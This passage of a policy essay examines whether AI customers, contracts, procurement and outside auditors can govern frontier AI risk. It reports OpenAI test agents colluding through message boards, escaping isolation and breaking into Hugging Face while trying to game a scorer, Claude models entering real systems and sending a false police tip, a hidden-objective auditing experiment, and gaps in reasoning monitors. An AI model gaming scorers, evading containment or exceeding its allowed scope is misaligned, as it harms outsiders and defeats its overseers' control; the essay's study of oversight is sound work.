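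These objections apply more to published scores than to a customer's own checks, since a hospital that samples notes from ordinary clinics is testing the tool in real use. But the hospital can't learn from those notes whether the same model would help someone attack a computer network, and it has no safe way or good reason to test that.

### Models that change without notice

A test shows how a model behaved on the day it was tested. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company wrote in "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI's standard tests before the release had looked good, although some of its expert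 testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Business customers can often avoid this kind of surprise by connecting their software to a dated version of a model, which the developer promises not to update. Developers eventually retire these versions, but customers can test a new one before switching. A hospital that buys its scribe from a software company depends on that company to use a dated version and test its replacement.

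Even a fixed version of a model can perform differently if the computers that run it change. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of task, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. Anthropic acknowledged in "A postmortem of three recent issues" that its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting. This supports the argument for internal governance, because users noticed a fault that the developer's tests had missed. But the users could not tell what had caused it, and only Anthropic could find and fix the bugs.

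Customers will notice a sudden change more easily than a small one. Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious errors in a hospital's AI scribe from 1% to 2%. The hospital would need to check about 2,300 notes from before the update and 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a standard statistical test. A hospital that reviews 100 notes a month would need almost two years to collect the second set, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the model again.

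A cheaper method is to keep a few hundred recordings, run them through the tool every week, and compare the new notes with the old ones. The notes will vary a little, but a large shift, such as notes that are suddenly a third longer, would give the hospital reason to look more closely. The comparison would not show whether the notes had become more dangerous. If the contract required notice of changes, the hospital would at least know when to look, provided the vendor knew about the changes.

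### What the answers leave out

All these tests rely on black-box access, in which a tester sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. In "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should also have "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built it, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results.

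White-box access makes it easier to find rare failures. Testers with only black-box access have to guess which inputs might cause trouble. With white-box access, they can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. They can also train a copy of the model a little further to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. This could reveal that a safety measure is superficial, which might not be apparent even from thousands of refusals.

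Outside-the-box access, which includes access to a model's training data, lets customers learn things they cannot learn from testing. A hospital could, for example, compare the training data with data on its own patients. Developers might give auditors this information under the proposals for outside oversight, but customers rarely get it.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much access matters. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward, even where that system was wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

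That result fits Casper's argument, but one failed team is weak evidence. The researchers had also planted the fault, partly through training documents that the successful teams could search. A fault that arose by accident might not be traceable to such documents. Even with full access to a model, an auditor might not understand why it gave a particular answer, because a large model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, and the methods for interpreting them are still developing.

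Customers can get white-box access by using an open-weight model. A hospital that downloads one can study its internals and avoid unannounced updates, because the model will not change until the hospital replaces it. But having the weights does not show the hospital how the developer built the model. Wan and colleagues found that open developers scored higher on average than closed ones, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30 out of 100. The hospital would also need specialists to interpret the model's internals, and it would have to run the model itself or pay another company to do so.

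### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test would be a larger version of the Anthropic experiment, with faults that matter to customers. For example, researchers could make a working AI medical scribe tend to omit allergies when two people speak at once, give it a hidden aim like the one Marks and colleagues planted, and replace its model with a worse one halfway through the trial. They could also add a false claim about safety testing to the developer's documents.

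Some teams would then get only what a hospital normally sees. Others would also get the documents and test reports that a strong contract would require, and the rest would have an auditor's access to the model, the developer's records and its staff. If every team had the same time and budget, the researchers could compare how many faults each found and how many false alarms it raised. Using several teams at each level of access would reduce the role of luck.

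If the teams with contract documents did nearly as well as those with an auditor's access, customers would have good reason to spend money on better contracts and more testing. If the contract teams repeatedly missed the hidden aim and the false claim, even a well-run hospital would need someone else to inspect the developer's internal work. The most likely result is probably that hospital teams would be better at finding missing allergies and auditors would be better at finding false claims about testing.

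Real incidents could provide evidence sooner. For each serious fault a developer has acknowledged, researchers could find out who noticed it first, how long that took, and whether customers' records already contained signs of it. The Bank of England and the FCA could also ask firms how many faults they have found in bought-in systems, and how. The answers would be more useful than firms' ratings of their own knowledge.

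## Risks that arise inside the developer

A model can harm people before it is sold, but advocates of internal governance mostly assume that harm comes from a product somebody chose to use. It therefore matters how often models cause harm before they are sold.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The usual example is a factory that sells cheap steel and fills the next town with smoke. Better-informed buyers don't solve the problem, because nothing is wrong with the steel. In Akerlof's market for used cars, by contrast, the buyer loses and so has a reason to pay for information. The townspeople could try to bargain with the factory only if they knew in advance who was going to harm them. The other remedies are liability, taxes and regulation, which all make the factory bear some of the cost of its smoke.

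### Three groups of risk

| Risk | Example | Who gets hurt | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled in use | A doctor signs a draft note without reading it | The customer's own patients | Prevent it by changing how staff use the tool |
| Inherited from the model | A model tends to record symptoms that patients have denied | Patients at every hospital whose scribe uses the model | Detect it, limit the damage or switch products, but not repair the model |
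| Reaching outsiders without a sale | A model under test attacks another company, or a thief copies a model and uses it for fraud | Anyone | Almost nothing |

A developer's own use of a model, called internal deployment, can cause harm even if the model is never sold. Developers let models write code and run experiments on company computers, often before customers can buy access to the models. They also test new models with some safeguards switched off to find out what the models can do. The danger to outsiders from such work was largely hypothetical until July 2026.

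### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), attributes about 95% of the agents to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

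In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software by using a particular weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

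Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but joined in anyway, though some refused. The effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to get past.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took login credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services, as OpenAI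 (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first public statement. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers, their data or the products they used.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, with the help of AI monitoring, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because of the break-in, which was how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI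 accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not understood why the message board mattered, and by the next day the agents had built another one.

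### Who could have stopped it

A hospital using an OpenAI model could not have prevented any of this. Even with an excellent inventory, careful reviewers and constant monitoring, it would have found nothing unusual in its records, because its product was working normally.

A contract could have required OpenAI to tell the hospital about serious incidents at the company, including those that did not affect the product. That would have helped the hospital decide how much freedom to give OpenAI's agents, but the notice would have come after the break-in. To prevent the break-in, the contract would have had to set rules for testing models the hospital was not buying, and let someone check that OpenAI followed them. Hugging Face had no reason to negotiate such terms, since it had no part in the test.

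Potential victims can still protect themselves to some extent, as Hugging Face's security team showed. The agents that attacked the company had run with reduced safeguards, but when the team tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team had to use an open-weight model instead.

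Whether an outside overseer would have done better depends on what it examined. A review just before release, like the one Hassabis proposed, would have missed a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. An examiner with access to incident records could have seen the observation in May and the alert in June. But that examiner might have agreed with the on-call staff, because the alert looked much less alarming before anyone knew what would follow.

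An examiner could also have asked which of OpenAI's safeguards covered its internal tests. OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The version available at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to detect such behaviour after the incident. Still, an examiner could have found the gap by comparing a list of tests with a list of monitors, without foreseeing the attack. OpenAI had a reason to switch off safeguards that stop a model from hacking, because it was measuring how well the model could hack, but a monitor that only warns staff would not have interfered with that measurement.

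The investigation by Wijk and colleagues gives some idea of how hard the work would be. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many far too long for a person to read in full. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and the fixes it planned, so they learned much more about the agents than about how the company had failed to stop them.

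### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

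In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A much larger search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). It now concluded that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

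The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Less severe cases came to light on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic described their real-world impact as minimal. The same day, police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had sent them a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, which on 18 July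 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

| Case | What an Anthropic customer's governance could have prevented | What a contract could have required | What an outside overseer could have seen |
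|---|---|---|---|
| Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests | Nothing | Proof from the testing partner that the internet connection was off | The live connection, or signs of it in the test logs |
| The AI Security Institute's tests | Nothing | Limits on internet access, agreed between Anthropic and the institute | The institute was itself the overseer, and chose to allow internet access |
| Unintended actions on real websites, such as the false tip | Nothing | Little, since the websites' owners had no part in the work | That Anthropic was letting models act on real websites without close enough supervision |

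The contracts that might have helped were those in which Anthropic was the customer, not those with the companies that buy its models. Anthropic was Irregular's customer and failed to check what Irregular had set up. It has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Procurement can therefore reduce some of the risk to outsiders, but in cases like this one the developer has to be the customer.

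The institute's tests suggest that outside scrutiny carries its own risks. Each additional organisation that tests a powerful model without its usual safeguards is another place where somebody could leave an internet connection open. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. An overseer that only read logs and interviewed staff would avoid this danger, but it couldn't check a model's abilities for itself.

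### Commercial incentives and self-disclosure

Developers can reply that they already have strong commercial reasons to prevent such incidents. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of the models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, was still on hold. OpenAI says its response caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. Both companies published long, often unflattering accounts of what had gone wrong.

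These responses are costly, but OpenAI had the same commercial incentives in May, when its staff saw the first warnings. Those incentives had already helped produce safeguards for paying customers. In a later test, giving the model ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had not extended such protections to the tests that put outsiders at risk. One company's lapse is limited evidence, and OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove some of the safeguards. But the lapse fits the theory of externalities, which predicts that a company will pay more attention to harm to its customers than to harm to strangers.

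OpenAI's disclosure is also weaker evidence of openness than it first appears, because OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Anthropic's disclosure in July is better evidence, because the company told organisations about intrusions they had not noticed. But it began looking only after OpenAI's announcement and did not find the January incident until August.

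These accounts also cannot show how many incidents other developers have missed or kept quiet. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing frontier development, partly because safety and security need to mature faster than models' capabilities. Its support suggests that it does not consider each developer's own incentives sufficient.

The incidents show that a model that hasn't been sold can still harm people outside the company that developed it, and OpenAI expects other companies' models to reach comparable capabilities soon. The known damage has been modest, and unread medical notes may well be hurting more people, so the incidents don't show that this kind of harm is the largest risk from AI today.

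### Finding out how common this is

The most useful evidence would be a count of incidents at every frontier developer, made by people with access to the companies' logs. They would need to search each company's records the same way and note who was harmed, whether a product was involved and who noticed the incident first. Wijk and colleagues could not say whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, because that question was outside their agreed scope.

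METR has called for investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Researchers could separately test whether outsiders would have acted sooner. They could recruit experienced examiners who do not already know the details of the case, show them OpenAI's records up to 27 June mixed with records of tests that set off alerts but proved harmless, and ask which tests to stop. If the examiners stopped the ExploitGym run without stopping most of the harmless tests, that would be good evidence that an outside overseer could have prevented the break-in. If they did no better than OpenAI's on-call staff, money might be better spent on automatic monitoring and stronger isolation, with outsiders checking that developers use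 them.

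## Whether customers have the power to change developers

A customer could reduce the risks inside a developer if it could make the developer change how it tests and guards its models. To do that, the customer needs something the developer wants, and it has to use that leverage to ask for those changes instead of a lower price.

### What developers want from customers

Developers want predictable revenue. Software sellers traditionally use contract renewals to persuade customers to commit to higher annual spending. In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, Palazzolo describes hearing many stories of big companies renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers. A company that won't commit to another year can still leave, so the developer has a reason to listen to it.

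Developers also want companies' data. A general-purpose model gets better at specialised work if its developer can learn from records such as a bank's past lending decisions. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) relays a report that a major US financial firm, a large utility and an enterprise software company had each turned down requests for data. A bank in that position could offer its data in exchange for an independent inspection of the developer's security. But companies that hold such data reportedly worry that sharing it would help a future competitor. Their bargaining power may also shrink, because developers are looking for ways to acquire the expertise without the data.

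### Why leaving is a weak threat

A customer's threat to leave works best when the customer has a better supplier to switch to. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three most common suppliers of models accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that financial firms named. Outside suppliers now provide 39% of UK financial firms' AI systems, up from 17% in 2022, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

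Switching software companies may not put any pressure on the developer, because competing products can run on the same underlying model. A hospital that dropped its AI scribe in protest and bought another could end up paying the same developer through a different company.

If every leading developer refuses outside inspection, a customer that insists on it has to do without frontier AI while its competitors use it. One developer might accept inspection to win such customers, and procurement pressure would then begin to work, but only if enough customers were prepared to switch developers.

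Small customers rarely get to negotiate, because neither side wants to pay lawyers to argue over a $20,000 contract. They accept the developer's standard terms. Large customers have more room, but models change faster than large organisations can complete a purchase. A hospital group might spend nine months negotiating an inspection of one model, only to find that the developer has moved on to the next. It would do better to bargain over how the developer tests every model. Business Quarter reports a more basic proposal from techUK, a trade association, which wants contracts in UK finance to say what happens if a developer withdraws a model.

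Developers can also choose who gets their most powerful models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it later extended access to government partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model. Less than six weeks before the announcement, the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, although a court had suspended the order by then. If even a hostile government wants early access, a bank that hopes to get it too has a reason to keep its demands on the developer modest.

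### What customers ask for

Most of the demands that customers make, or that advisers recommend, concern price, data and continuity. Sweeney (2026), a consultant to small and mid-sized companies, gives a fairly typical list in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*. She recommends price caps, written renewal and exit terms, data in formats that other products can read, and a check on who would run the supplier if its leader left. She also advises buyers to keep permissions and audit trails in-house and to agree on measures of success before launch. These demands are sensible, but a developer could meet all of them without changing how it tests a model for dangerous abilities.

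This evidence is limited because contracts are usually confidential and a company might ask for safety terms without telling a journalist. The executives who spoke to Nguyen did want "assurances of controllability", and techUK's proposals include more consistent assurance of suppliers. But a bank's assurance team will naturally start by checking whether the product works and whether the bank's data is safe.

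Customers sometimes have good reasons to want fewer safeguards. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A public health agency has to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for that work. Similar pressure from a customer with a weaker case could make a model less safe, so what customers use their power for matters as well as how much they have.

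### A demand that nobody makes alone

Customers might ask for too little safety even if they all wanted more. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same developer's model. Getting the developer to accept an independent security inspection would cost $200,000 in lawyers, experts and staff time, and the inspection would be worth $10,000 to each hospital. A hospital that paid for this alone would lose $190,000, even though the hospitals as a group would have a net gain of $9.8 million.

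| Hospitals sharing the cost | Cost to each | Net gain or loss to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | −$190,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 100 | $2,000 | +$8,000 |
| 1,000 | $200 | +$9,800 |

Any group of more than 20 hospitals would gain more than it paid for the inspection. But a hospital outside the group gets the full $10,000 benefit without paying, so each would rather let others pay. If they all wait, the inspection never happens, and the developer could take this as a lack of interest.

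The hospitals also have to persuade the developer. If the inspection would cost the developer $5 million and each hospital brings in $10,000 in profit, the developer would lose far less by letting one hospital leave than by agreeing to the inspection. More than 500 hospitals would have to threaten to leave, and the developer would have to believe them.

A buyers' group can help with both problems. It could ask each hospital to pledge $2,000, payable only if 100 hospitals sign up, so that none risks paying for a campaign that fails. It could also negotiate for all its members at once. Competition law may limit agreements among rival companies to boycott a supplier, but it is less likely to restrict sharing the cost of an inspection.

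Shared standards reduce the cost to customers of demanding evidence from a developer, because the developer can prepare it once for everyone. If a shared standard cut that cost from $200,000 to $5,000, a single hospital would gain by making the demand alone. But developers and customers could settle on a standard that is too easy to meet.

Insurers can pool benefits that are spread over many customers. If five insurers each covered 200 of the hospitals and would otherwise have to pay the $10,000 in losses per hospital, the inspection would save each insurer $2 million. One insurer could pay the whole $200,000 and still profit, even though its four rivals would benefit for free. It could also refuse to cover hospitals whose developer had not passed an inspection, or charge them more.

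Insurers can do this only if they know roughly how much an inspection reduces losses. Without that information, an insurer may exclude AI from its policies, which gives customers a reason to be careful but doesn't give the developer a list of things to fix.

None of these arrangements gives customers much reason to pay for the safety of strangers. If the inspection cost $200,000 and were worth only $100 to each hospital, or $100,000 in total, even a perfectly organised group of hospitals would turn it down, regardless of whether a secure model would save everyone else $5 million. Liability could change this by making customers or developers pay for harm to outsiders, which would give their insurers a reason to care about that harm.

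### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A big enough customer can put pressure on a developer by itself. For example, the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, recently tried to make Anthropic remove limits on the use of its models.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026, they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

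In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat its services as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide them without the restrictions.

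Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "we are very close here".

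#### Each side's reasons

The Pentagon objected to a private company having a say in lawful military decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He said the company's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

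Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the argument was mostly about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on this ground, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will be available.

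Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also said that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic's limits on these uses existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically, see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

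Both sides had a serious argument. The military, unlike Anthropic, answers to elected officials. But Anthropic knew more about how its model fails, and a customer that wants to use a product for something its maker considers unsafe should at least want to know why.

#### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
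|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Early ruling | Suspended the government's actions on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
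| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The court found no evidence that sabotage was likely. A customer's trust or distrust may have little to do with whether the supplier deserves it. The court also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

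Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the appeals court needed no evidence of bad intent because the majority read the 2018 law as concerning Anthropic's actions rather than its motives. Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not use old versions forever. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

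On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

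#### How much the pressure achieved

In ordinary bargaining, Anthropic was willing to give up most of its restrictions, but it kept the last two even under threats that it estimated could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Some developers may therefore refuse even their largest customers on points they consider essential. Anthropic saw its refusal as protecting a safety limit, but a developer could also refuse in order to protect a bad practice.

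Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the department. In a leaked memo, Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". The episode shows how a customer can get around one developer's refusal by going to another. Likewise, a customer that wants more safety needs at least one developer willing to provide it.

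The Pentagon's strongest threats also came from its powers as part of the government. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. No hospital or bank could have caused that by cancelling a contract. The case is better evidence of a government's power over a developer than of customers' power.

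### Green buildings in California

Governments can also influence a market by changing what they buy. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Most of these rules specified LEED, a certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council. The rules did not apply to private developers, so any increase in private certification would suggest the cities' purchasing had influenced the wider market.

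The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect. Simcoe and Toffel instead compared 26 cities that adopted the rules with 180 that did not but were similar in size and in the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of concern for the environment. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match.

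For each year a city's rule had been in force, private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED than in the matched cities. The average total was 7.4 buildings per city over the period, so Simcoe and Toffel describe the effect as a 30% increase. Registrations also rose by 12% in neighbouring cities that had no such rule, which makes it less likely that the increase came simply from officials in the cities with rules giving green projects faster permits.

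The study also suggests why this happened. Architects and builders had little reason to train in LEED until clients asked for it, and clients were reluctant to ask until enough people had trained. City governments could break the deadlock by guaranteeing some demand. The number of accredited professionals rose by about 22% in cities with a rule and 10% in neighbouring ones. A further analysis indicated that increases in accredited professionals and in green buildings each led to the other.

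When Simcoe and Toffel compared each city before and after it adopted a rule, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. It remained significant in the neighbouring cities, where the sample was larger. The matched comparison may also not account for differences between the cities that the researchers did not measure.

The market for AI audits has a similar deadlock. Few firms can inspect a frontier developer, partly because few customers pay for inspections, and customers can hardly demand a service that barely exists. If several governments bought only from developers that had passed an independent audit, new auditors could get enough work to start. LEED was also at an early stage when the cities adopted their rules, which makes it a more useful comparison for AI auditing than a mature market would be.

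But governments are unusually important customers in construction. Simcoe and Toffel cite an estimate that governments account for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and warn against assuming the same effect where the government's share is small. Government spending on AI is growing fast, but frontier developers also sell to businesses and consumers around the world, so any one government's share of their income is probably much smaller.

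Private property developers also had their own reasons to build green, such as lower energy bills and rents that several studies found to be 3–5% higher. A hospital, by contrast, may not attract more patients by choosing an AI scribe whose developer has good internal security. Publicity alone has not created such an incentive, since AI developers' scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell despite years of public rankings.

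A single AI model can serve thousands of customers, so if a developer made its main model safer to satisfy a government, its other customers would benefit immediately. But the developer could instead sell the government a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave its other products unchanged. A purchasing rule would have a wider effect if it covered the developer's internal practices as well as the product on sale.

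Simcoe and Toffel measured how many buildings sought a certificate, not how much energy they saved. They also warn that a government can lock a market into a poor standard, especially one written by companies that hope to avoid stricter regulation. A rule requiring AI audits could likewise produce many certificates without making developers safer.

### Looking inside the contracts

A regulator or university could find out what customers are achieving by collecting several hundred renewal contracts in confidence, along with each side's earlier drafts. Researchers would record what each customer asked for, what it got, and whether each term concerned price, data, continuity or the developer's safety practices. They would need the drafts because a final contract without a safety term could mean either that the developer refused one or that nobody asked for one.

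The researchers would then need to check whether developers had changed their practices. For example, if 50 banks obtained a promise of independent security inspections, the researchers would check whether the inspections took place and whether the developer fixed the problems inspectors found. Some customers would get terms that the developer had already decided to offer everyone, so the researchers would also have to check whether the developer's plans came before the customers' demands.

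Governments could also introduce purchasing rules for AI at different times, which would allow a study like the one in California. There are too few frontier developers to compare reliably, but researchers could compare how many auditors start work in each country and how many private customers begin asking for audits. If both numbers grew faster where the rules applied, and inspections led developers to fix faults, that would show that customers can change developers. If customers won lower prices and better exit terms while developers' internal practices stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against relying on procurement for safety.

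## Whether auditors stay independent of the developers they audit

If customers cannot make a developer change its internal practices, outside auditors may have to find the faults. But hardly any customer will see the evidence the auditor saw. A hospital that reads "we found no serious problems" is relying on the auditor's word instead of the developer's. That is an improvement only if the auditor would have reported a serious problem.

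### How a finding can bend

A developer that chooses its own auditor can get a misleading report even if no auditor lies. Suppose five firms could audit a developer that deserves to fail, and each has a 20% chance of passing it by honest mistake. If somebody else picks the firm at random, the developer has a 20% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if the developer can consult all five first and hire one that seems satisfied, assuming the firms' mistakes are independent.

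When developers pay their auditors, each audit firm has a reason to approve what it finds. An auditor who wants next year's contract can test a little less thoroughly or accept a doubtful explanation. Compensation can also take the form of access to models. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). But METR acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (units of model use that customers normally pay for). An evaluator whose research depends on early access to models has something to lose if a developer stops cooperating.

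An auditor's access determines which faults it can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor who had access only to the finished model could have written a truthful report that missed the danger.

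Redaction changes the report after the auditor has finished. If an auditor gives three reasons for concern and the developer redacts the evidence for two of them as trade secrets, readers see a weaker case than the auditor made.

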